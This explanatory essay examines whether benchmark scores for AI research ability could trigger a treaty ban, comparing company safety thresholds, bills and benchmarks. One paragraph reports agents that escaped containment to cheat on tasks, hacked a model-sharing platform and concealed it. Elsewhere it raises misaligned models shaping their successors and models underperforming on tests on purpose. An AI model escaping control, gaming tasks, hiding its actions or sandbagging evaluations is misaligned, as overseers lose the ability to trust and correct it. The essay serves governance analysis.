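# Using tests of AI research ability to decide which models a treaty prohibits

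## Why states are considering a limit on AI research ability

AI research ability is how much of the work of designing, engineering and improving AI systems an AI model can do. During 2026, employees of AI companies, campaigners and some heads of government began to ask for international arrangements that would apply once models have too much of this ability or other dangerous ones. In the strictest version, a treaty would ban anyone from building, keeping or using a model that reached a set level of AI research ability, as measured by a test. No such treaty exists, and the texts that governments have signed so far are much vaguer. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers work, signed the main ones at their launch.

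### Models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make one by running an enormous amount of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and gradually changing the weights until the network is good at predicting text and then at carrying out tasks. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model. A developer can keep them on its own machines and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take the weights back. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of the original training.

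A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers get it to do long tasks by running it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do noticeably more in a better scaffold. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Rules about AI need a point at which they begin to apply. A capability threshold sets that point at a level of ability, while a compute threshold sets it at a total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In a treaty, the legal trigger is the finding of fact that brings an obligation into force for a particular model. A prohibited model is one that the treaty forbids because it is above the threshold.

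In AI research, a team at a developer thinks of a change to the way it trains models, writes the code, and runs experiments on a small model. From the results, the team decides whether the gain is real and will hold in a full-size model. It then has to keep a very large training run going for weeks. Models already do much of this work, most visibly the coding. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

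### Why a feedback loop worries people

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building their own successors with little human input. It is called recursive because a better model does better research, which produces an even better model.

A simple calculation shows why AI's ability to speed up AI research attracts so much attention, and why people disagree about it. Suppose a team without AI help needs twelve months to produce a new generation of model, and each generation doubles the speed of work on the next. The generations then take twelve months, six, three, and so on, and the total never passes twenty-four months, however many there are. But if each generation also requires twice as much work as the last, because the easy improvements have gone, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and a new generation still arrives every twelve months. Whether progress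 accelerates therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder.

Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments to finish, a model that writes all the code instantly only doubles the project's speed. Anthropic's figures measure the amount of code written, and an eightfold rise in that is compatible with a much smaller rise in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

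Forecasts of recursive self-improvement differ on how it would unfold as well as how fast. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, expects it to compress years of development into days. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), quoted Chaudhry but described a more gradual arrival, through compounding improvements in models, tools and the systems that connect them. A gradual arrival is in some ways harder to write a legal limit for, because there is no single obvious point at which to set it.

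One fear is that if the loop takes hold, AI capabilities could advance faster than safety testing, security work and legislation, which proceed at a human pace. Another concerns alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. If a misaligned model does the research, it helps to shape its successors, and the people nominally in charge depend more and more on AI to tell them whether anything has gone wrong. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that misalignment and recursive self-improvement "kind of go hand in hand", and called it insane to give control of such a process to a system that is not clearly aligned.

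Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the point more strongly in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), arguing that once models are more capable than the people who train them, those people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. That seems too quick, since people do supervise specialists who know more than they do, with varying success. But an incident in the summer of 2026 made the worry less abstract. In Martin's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concealed what they were doing. Control failed even though these models still had human researchers around them.

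### Why no company will stop alone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in favour of deliberately slowing the rate at which the best models improve, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown but none will go first without assurance that the others will not take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

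Anthropic had made a similar argument in June. According to the newspaper Dawn, the company said that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else. It said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, and rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who oversees it. Anthropic cited the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

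Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's call was not genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days before. Stokel-Walker wrote that, to sceptics, such warnings can look like business strategy, a way to bring regulators' scrutiny to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. The sceptics may be right, but a company's motives have little bearing on whether the coordination problem is real. If it is, a solution has to bind competitors in several countries at once, which states can do through a treaty.

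### From a scientists' statement to a leaders' call

The idea of an international limit on AI self-improvement predates the events of 2026. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement listing several red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is clear enough as a principle but far too loose for a law, because a developer could give explicit human approval just by clicking a button for each training run.

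More than 200 prominent figures, including former heads of state, ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of AI developers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The signatories did not insist on particular next steps, but eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* summarised the path they sketched: nations draft the lines, scientists publish standards that others can verify, global forums endorse them, and a binding treaty eventually follows.

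In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that this carries a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of development deliberately.

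They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, a narrower request than some of the coverage might suggest. They did not ask for a limit or say at what level of ability one should apply. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the scheme can work only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

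On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, headed the list, which included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

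This last phrase is the closest governments have come to endorsing a capability line. The leaders asked states to *explore* an institution that would *convene* them when a threshold was crossed. They did not specify a threshold or mention AI research as the ability in question. A treaty that prohibits models above a set level of AI research ability would be far more demanding, although it could grow out of this proposal.

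The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of the following day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). By 2 November, the list of signatories had grown to about 30 countries (Slovak news site Teraz.sk, *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*, 2026).

A week later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and companies for a second text. Nine governments, this time including France, the United Kingdom and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories cited the September call as part of the groundwork and committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to risks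 from growing autonomy and loss of control. Developers promised to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use.

The Paris Call declaration sets no threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the declaration was too weak. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

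### The demand for a common threshold

CeSIA had already signed a much more specific civil society statement on recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It published the statement with The Future Society and the conference organiser AI Safety Connect on 24 September, three days after the leaders' call. The signatories welcomed the call and urged governments to limit RSI until it can be done safely.

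The signatories objected that AI companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and some of these contain thresholds for AI research ability. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but OpenAI determines when the risk is unacceptable. The signatories asked governments to use the companies' limits as a starting point for one common threshold, to have it independently verified, and to open negotiations at once on international thresholds and an authority able to check them. They also wanted auditors, not the companies, to choose the scope of the tests.

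Others who share the underlying worry propose restrictions that don't depend on a capability limit. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute followed Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, in asking countries to press companies to limit the *use* of recursive self-improvement immediately. This would restrict what companies do with their models, whereas a capability limit restricts which models may exist. Brakel also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for a design rule that would forbid anyone from building a system to be able to improve itself autonomously. More than 60 organisations and experts would stop frontier AI altogether, as the Business and Human Rights Centre reported in *60+ civil society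 organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

### The case for a capability line

The main reason to prefer a limit on AI research ability is that it targets the models people fear. If the danger is a model that can carry on AI research by itself, a rule against such models covers the dangerous cases and leaves other models alone. A moratorium on frontier AI would also stop models that help doctors or translate documents and have no prospect of starting a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

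In practice, the most important alternative to a limit on research ability is a limit on the number of operations used in training. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and the run needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can in principle find. But the number of operations is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two changes. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the figure above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Suppose also, for illustration, that better methods halve the number of operations needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a developer could comply with the treaty and still train a model as capable as one that would have taken eight times the limit when the treaty was new.

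States could write a falling compute limit into the treaty. But to decide how fast it should fall, somebody has to estimate how much ability a given number of operations produces, and states hoped to avoid that measurement by counting operations. A compute threshold also largely misses improvements made after training. A new scaffold adds nothing to the count, and a round of fine-tuning adds very little, though either can make a model more capable. The threshold can also prohibit a very large model that does something harmless.

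Perhaps the best argument for a limit on AI research ability is political, because governments can agree to it even though they disagree about how soon AI will be able to do AI research, or whether it ever will without people. A government that thinks such AI is decades away gives up almost nothing by accepting a prohibition that begins only when the ability appears, and one that expects it next year is protected when it thinks it will need to be. A compute threshold restricts both from the day it enters into force.

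One large difficulty with limiting ability is that a test generally cannot show what a model can do until the model exists, whereas computing operations can be counted in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in August 2026 that there were no agreed signals for when self-improving behaviour should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Anyone who would use a test result as that signal, and base a legal prohibition on it, has to accept five distinct claims, which can be set out as the premises of an argument.

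1. **The ability can be defined.** States can describe the AI research ability they mean to prohibit precisely enough that two of them, looking at the same facts about the same model, would agree on whether the model has it.

2. **A test tracks it.** Some benchmark or other procedure gives results that rise with this ability in real research work, and the result that marks the line corresponds to the level of ability that the states had in mind.

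3. **The test brings out what the model can do.** The testers obtain something close to the model's best performance, even if they have limited time and an inferior scaffold, and even if the developer or the model has a reason to do badly.

4. **A model that passes stays below the line.** Later fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more computing power at the time of use do not lift a permitted model over the threshold, or else they do so slowly enough for a new test to catch it.

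5. **A body that rivals trust can certify the result.** Some certifier, meaning a body whose finding that a model is below the line has legal effect, can get enough access to test the models of competing companies and countries, and those competitors will accept its findings when the answer is unwelcome.

A treaty can prohibit or permit a model based on its result on a test of AI research ability.

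## Which ability would be prohibited

Two rival states can apply a prohibition in the same way only if they agree on what it means. There is plenty of existing wording on which to test whether they would agree, because AI developers have published thresholds for AI research ability, and in 2026 members of the US Congress began drafting their own definitions. Developers and legislators have defined the ability in roughly four ways: by the tasks a model can complete, by the human job it can take over, by whether AI research could continue without people, and by how much the model speeds up AI progress.

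These wordings describe different abilities rather than points on a single scale. A model might speed up research a great deal without replacing everyone who does it, or replace them all without making research faster. Some of the wordings also describe a company more than a model, so they fit poorly in a treaty that prohibits models.

### Tasks and jobs

The simplest definition is a list of tasks. Anthropic took roughly this approach in its first safety policy, from 2023. It used a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" to test how far a model could act on its own, according to its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Two inspectors who run the same tasks on the same model, with the same scaffold and budget, should get about the same result, which is most of what the first premise requires.

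According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped fixed tests in October 2024, after about a year, and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. Its reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Having to revise tests is a bigger problem for a treaty than it was for Anthropic, because a company can rewrite a test in a week, while states may need years to ratify an amendment.

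A job is harder to define than a task, but it is closer to what people worry about. In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold that it summarised as "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work". Most people in the field know roughly what a junior researcher does, but that work changes once models can do part of it. If Claude writes the code, the company hires juniors to check it or to plan experiments, and the model then has to automate that work as well. If the threshold refers to whatever juniors currently do, it therefore rises as models improve. It could instead refer to the job as it was in March 2025, but then somebody would have to write down what the job involved, which would turn the definition back into a list of tasks.

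OpenAI keeps its threshold from shifting over time by using a fixed year as the baseline. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At that level OpenAI requires stronger security but does not stop development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

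### Full automation

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, no longer has an entry-level test. The company now asks whether its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was nowhere near this standard. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a similar level. A model reaches it if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

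The word "any" would cause disputes in a treaty because it is ambiguous. Google presumably means that the model could do the work of every team, but the phrase can also mean the work of at least one team. A state that wanted a rival's model prohibited would argue for the second reading.

OpenAI's higher level, Critical, covers a model that is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI counts the level as reached if it sees either a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a lagging indicator, an increase in the speed of progress. It would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

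A more careful attempt came from a group of researchers at Western and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Lab. After a two-day workshop, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to make the red line that scientists had drawn in Beijing in 2024 more usable. Their stricter threshold applies when AI agents can "rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human assistance". They then explained each term:

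- "Rapidly" means, for example, within one year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" are enough to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little compute" is less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training at the time.
- "Little human assistance" is no more than the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills.

Counting a hundred times the computing power of a leading developer's training as "little" is generous. Still, the definition gives a number or an example for each term, which most of the company wordings do not, and experts from rival countries agreed on it. However, they agreed on it for a modest purpose. Clymer and colleagues called their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and warned that the stricter one may never be crossed.

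### The pace of progress

Most people who fear full automation do so because they expect it to make AI progress much faster. But IFP, a US think tank that studied the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, acknowledges that full automation may only keep the present trend going, for instance because data runs short. If faster progress is the danger, it seems more direct to put speed in the definition.

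Anthropic would also treat its threshold as met if it saw or expected "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". In the company's example, developers in an ordinary year train with 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so models improve as though computing power had grown 9-fold. At double the rate, developers would make two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

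The example implies a higher bar for the AI than the word "double" suggests. AI that does research mainly improves the methods. If computing power still grows 3-fold, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3) for the total to reach 81. So AI would have to triple the pace at which methods improve to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic itself says that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

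The doubling must also meet several conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected, and twice as fast as the best pace it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

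Anthropic needed three wordings in less than five months to arrive at this threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in capabilities or more productive researchers, and in April the company said it meant the former. In July it revised the threshold again to settle how it applies if AI contributes a great deal but overall progress stays flat. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic was writing a rule for itself and could ask the drafters what they meant. Rival states would read a treaty with less goodwill, and each would look for an interpretation that permits its own models.

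Even when people agree on wording, they disagree about whether AI progress has accelerated. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The two used different measures, so both could be right. A treaty that refers to the rate of AI progress without naming a measure would be open to the same dispute.

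Google's wording leaves even more room for interpretation. Its lower level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number for "substantially". A newly trained model that nobody has yet used for research also cannot meet the description, however capable it is, because the description requires past use.

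### The objections to OpenAI's fivefold level

OpenAI gives a number for its lagging indicator, which is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". It gives four weeks as an example of such a time, and the pace has to hold "sustainably for several months".

The online post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes two objections to this wording. One is that the threshold is reached too late. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 pace makes thirty months' worth of progress before it meets the condition. The post puts the total at about three years, and contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two.

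OpenAI's framework contains part of an answer, because the company would also halt if the leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", appeared before the lagging one. The High level comes earlier still, and OpenAI says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on safety and security for the Critical level. These provisions are less reassuring because the framework includes no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

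Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five are also hard to compare directly. Anthropic discounts gains that come from extra staff and computing power, while OpenAI compares today's pace with 2024 and mentions no such deduction. If new chips and employees had doubled OpenAI's pace since 2024, AI would need to contribute only a further factor of 2.5 to reach five. OpenAI's requirement that the model be "causing" the improvement could imply the same deduction, but its framework is unclear on this point.

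Late detection is a more serious problem for a treaty than for a company policy. A company can at least stop when it notices that its research has been running at five times the old speed with a model's help. States that want to prevent such a model from existing gain little from a sign that appears only after people have used it for months.

The post also objects that the threshold has no defined unit, and this objection seems right to me if the wording is read as law. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or specify how long several months are. A developer can release the same total gain as one new generation or as five small updates, so a count of generations depends partly on marketing. The post proposes replacing the whole threshold with one based on tasks that take a person two months, judged by an independent body.

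### A model's ability or a company's

If a treaty defines prohibited models by the speed of research, the same model could be prohibited or permitted depending on how hard research has become. Anthropic's July 2026 revision shows this problem most clearly. If research became so much harder that progress would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI restored that pace, the AI would be doubling the speed of progress relative to a world without it. But the overall pace would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not count its threshold as crossed. Had research stayed as easy as before, a model with the same weights making the same contribution could have crossed it.

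A score on a set of tasks describes a model run with a particular scaffold and budget, whereas an acceleration factor describes an organisation. The factor depends on how many researchers the organisation has, how good their data is, how many chips they can use for experiments, and how far they have reorganised their work around AI. Google acknowledges this when explaining its security measures, saying it expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone".

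Clymer and colleagues' other threshold depends on the organisation using the AI. It concerns AI agents that automate most of a laboratory's internal research and engineering. A laboratory crosses it when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than "laying off half of the lab's software engineers and researchers". Where the threshold falls depends on what the agents do. If they make each employee *m* times as productive, giving them up leaves 1/*m* of the laboratory's effective workforce, while the layoffs leave half. The threshold is therefore at *m* = 2, whatever the laboratory's size.

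But the agents might work alongside the staff as extra workers. A laboratory with *H* people and agents that do the work of *A* people would then have the labor of *H* people if it gave up the agents, and of *H*/2 + *A* people if it laid off half its staff. Giving up the agents is the greater loss only if *A* is more than *H*/2. Agents that do the work of 300 people would therefore put a laboratory of 500 people over the threshold, but a laboratory of 2,000 would be well under it.

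The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, treats the two properties separately. It would make certain government testing agreements conditional on testers evaluating a model's ability to do AI research autonomously, and on the developer disclosing, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model, including an estimate of how much of that use went without human review. This division is sensible for gathering information, but a treaty still has to choose which of the two properties it prohibits.

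### What legislators have written

Other legislators have written broader definitions and left the details to an agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would give developers seven days to report evidence that a model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The duty would apply where the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The Secretary of Commerce would set the thresholds for which models the law covers.

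The clause sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and "when unprompted" is stranger, because nearly all AI research by models begins with an instruction from a person. Read literally, the clause would not cover a model that ran a whole research programme after a one-sentence request. The vagueness may be tolerable in a reporting law, where a cautious reading leads to an unnecessary report. Under a prohibition, a cautious reading could mean losing a model that cost billions of dollars to build.

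Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill to ban models that recursively self-improve, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). His Human Control Over AI Act would also ban any model that alters its basic goals, or the controls for containing it and shutting it down, without a person's involvement. The ban would lift only after federal safeguards were in place and an agency had given its approval.

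The part about shutdown controls is fairly concrete, since an inspector can look for a changed setting. "Recursively self-improve" is much vaguer. Claude already writes most of the code merged at Anthropic, including code that presumably goes into its successors, yet Anthropic maintains that it has not reached recursive self-improvement. A rival government could accept the same facts and conclude that it has. Within one country, an agency can decide whether the term applies, but two rival states would have to define it in the treaty or agree on who decides.

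### Three hard cases

The choice of definition matters most for models that do some of what people fear but not all of it. The table gives the likely verdicts in three such cases and what an outside inspector would need to see.

| Definition | Same model at a rich and a poor laboratory | Model does the work, people choose the direction | A thousand copies of a modest model | What an inspector needs |
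|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Same verdict | Prohibited, if the tasks come with a stated goal | Depends on how many copies the test allows | Full access to the model |
| Entry-level job | Same verdict, if the job description is fixed | Probably prohibited | Prohibited only if the copies count as one worker | Full access, and an agreed job description |
| Full automation | Can differ, if the wording includes cost | Permitted | Prohibited only if the copies need no direction | A view of how the laboratory works |
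| Acceleration factor | Can differ | Can be prohibited | Can be prohibited | Internal records, and an estimate of progress without AI |

Suppose the rich and the poor laboratory hold identical model weights. The rich one has plenty of chips, so staff work takes 80 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 20 percent. At the poor one, researchers queue for chips, so staff work takes 30 percent and waiting takes 70 percent. A model that makes staff work ten times faster cuts a project at the rich laboratory to 8 + 20 = 28 percent of its former length, making it about 3.6 times as fast. At the poor laboratory, the project still takes 3 + 70 = 73 percent as long, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast.

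If progress is proportional to the number of projects, only the rich laboratory has exceeded a twofold limit. The poor laboratory could therefore keep the model legally, but selling the weights to the rich one would make the model prohibited. The rich laboratory could comply by keeping the model away from its researchers. A limit that works this way may be reasonable, but it regulates how companies use AI rather than which models may exist.

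A cost condition also gives different results for different laboratories. Suppose it costs $400,000 a year to run a model as a full-time researcher. At a laboratory that pays its researchers $500,000, the model is well within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost. At one that pays $60,000, the model exceeds the limit because it costs more than six times as much as a person.

Even with a defined task, testers can be sure of reaching the same verdict only if they test the same version of the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, June 2026) describes new measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on systems for training large models. A tester using the restricted product could find less research ability than the underlying model has. The treaty would have to specify that the model be tested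 without such restrictions.

IFP distinguishes software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, from research taste, which means judging which experiments are worth trying. This distinction matters in the case where people choose the direction. If five senior researchers at a laboratory pick the experiments and a model does everything else, the model has very likely automated the entry-level job, since juniors mostly carry out other people's plans. A ban on full automation would not cover the model, because it has not replaced the entire research staff.

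That would be a large gap in the ban. If choosing experiments used to take 5 percent of a project's time, and the model does the other 95 percent almost instantly, the laboratory could work up to twenty times as fast with five people still in charge. Experiments take time to run, so the real figure would be lower. But a developer could avoid the ban just by keeping a few people on staff. The best argument for permitting the model is that those people can still notice a problem and stop. How well they can do this depends on whether five people can follow what they are approving at that speed.

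How much a thousand copies of a model can achieve depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise a good result. Suppose one copy solves a given research problem 1 percent of the time. If the copies fail independently and a program can check the answers, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. The true chance is lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Running many copies could work for speeding up a training program, because a computer can time the result. It helps far less with deciding what to research next, because somebody has to pick the good idea out of a thousand.

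This model would seem modest in a test that runs one copy once, but a laboratory running a thousand copies might be well over an acceleration limit. Cost also matters. If each copy costs $5 an hour and the thousand together replace one researcher who costs $250 an hour, the copies are 20 times as expensive as the person and fall outside Anthropic's limit. Once computing becomes four times cheaper, the same model comes within it. States could limit how many copies anyone may run together, but that would mean limiting computing power, which the capability line was supposed to make unnecessary.

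### What an outsider could check

An inspector with full access to a model can run tasks on it without knowing much about the company that built it. But to check an acceleration factor, the inspector needs the company's research records. The inspector must also estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Google says it may use information about its own progress to judge whether it is near its thresholds, partly because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this kind of research. That is a good reason for Google to use this evidence, but an inspector would have to get most of it from Google.

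States could make acceleration more like a property of a model by defining a standard organisation in the treaty. They might ask how much faster a laboratory with a fixed number of staff, chips and months would progress with the model. Clymer and colleagues similarly specify a year, a limit on computing power and a few helpers. But running their experiment would mean letting a model try to reach catastrophic capabilities, and even a harmless version would occupy a laboratory for months, so testers would have to predict the outcome from smaller tasks.

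Rival states are therefore most likely to apply the prohibition in the same way if it lists tasks with a required score and fixes the scaffold, number of copies, computing budget and amount of human help. The same weights would then get the same result wherever they were, and the states could choose to treat a thousand copies as one system. This wording would leave out acceleration and full automation, which are the reasons for the treaty, so its value depends on whether scores on such tasks rise with the ability to do real AI research.

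## What existing tests of AI research ability measure

A treaty can use a threshold score on a list of tasks to decide which models to prohibit only if the score reflects the ability that worries the states. The degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is meant to measure is called validity. A written driving exam gives consistent results, but it has low validity as a test of whether someone can park a car.

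A test must meet a higher standard of validity to support a prohibition than to compare models. A developer comparing its new model with its old one only needs a test on which better models score higher. States that prohibit models scoring above 70 percent must also know what a model at 70 percent can do in an AI laboratory that a model at 65 percent cannot. Few benchmarks provide this information, and a five-point difference may reflect a trivial gain in ability at one end of the scale and a very large one at the other.

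No single benchmark covers all of AI research. Epoch AI has divided the work at a frontier developer into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A benchmark usually includes only a few such tasks, mostly ones that a computer can grade.

### Tests that a computer can grade

In most tests of AI research ability, testers run a model in a scaffold on a machine with some chips, and give the model a goal, some starting code and a time limit. The goal includes a number to improve, such as a program's running time or a small model's accuracy. The model writes code and runs experiments until the time is up. A program then calculates the final number, and the testers compare it with what people achieved on the same task.

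Three older benchmarks show the range of what existing tests measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published RE-Bench in November 2024. OpenAI published MLE-bench in October 2024 and PaperBench in April 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Scoring | Human result | First AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a chip | 0 for the starting code, 1 for a strong expert solution | 24 percent of 71 eight-hour attempts matched or beat the expert solution | Four times the human score with 2 hours, half of it with 32 hours |
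| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle | Comparison with the original leaderboard | Human entrants set the scores needed for a medal | A medal in 16.9 percent of competitions |
| PaperBench | Rebuild the experiments of 20 published papers without the authors' code | 8,316 small criteria, graded by another model | 41.4 percent on three of the papers after 48 hours | 21.0 percent on all 20 |

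Whether AI agents outscore human experts on RE-Bench depends on the time limit. With two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. A treaty that prohibited any model able to outscore human experts would have prohibited the models behind those agents under the two-hour limit and permitted them under the other two. Each limit is reasonable, so the states would have to write one into the treaty and explain why outscoring experts under that limit shows that a model is dangerous.

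Scores have since risen a long way. By January 2026, a scaffold called ML-Master 2.0 had won medals in 56.4 percent of MLE-bench competitions. METR added the RE-Bench problems to the larger set of tasks it uses to calculate its time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. By the spring of 2026, that larger set was nearing the limit of what it could measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, quotes METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. PaperBench scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the grading model as well as the model being tested.

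### One task, repeated for a year

Anthropic also repeats a single task every time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

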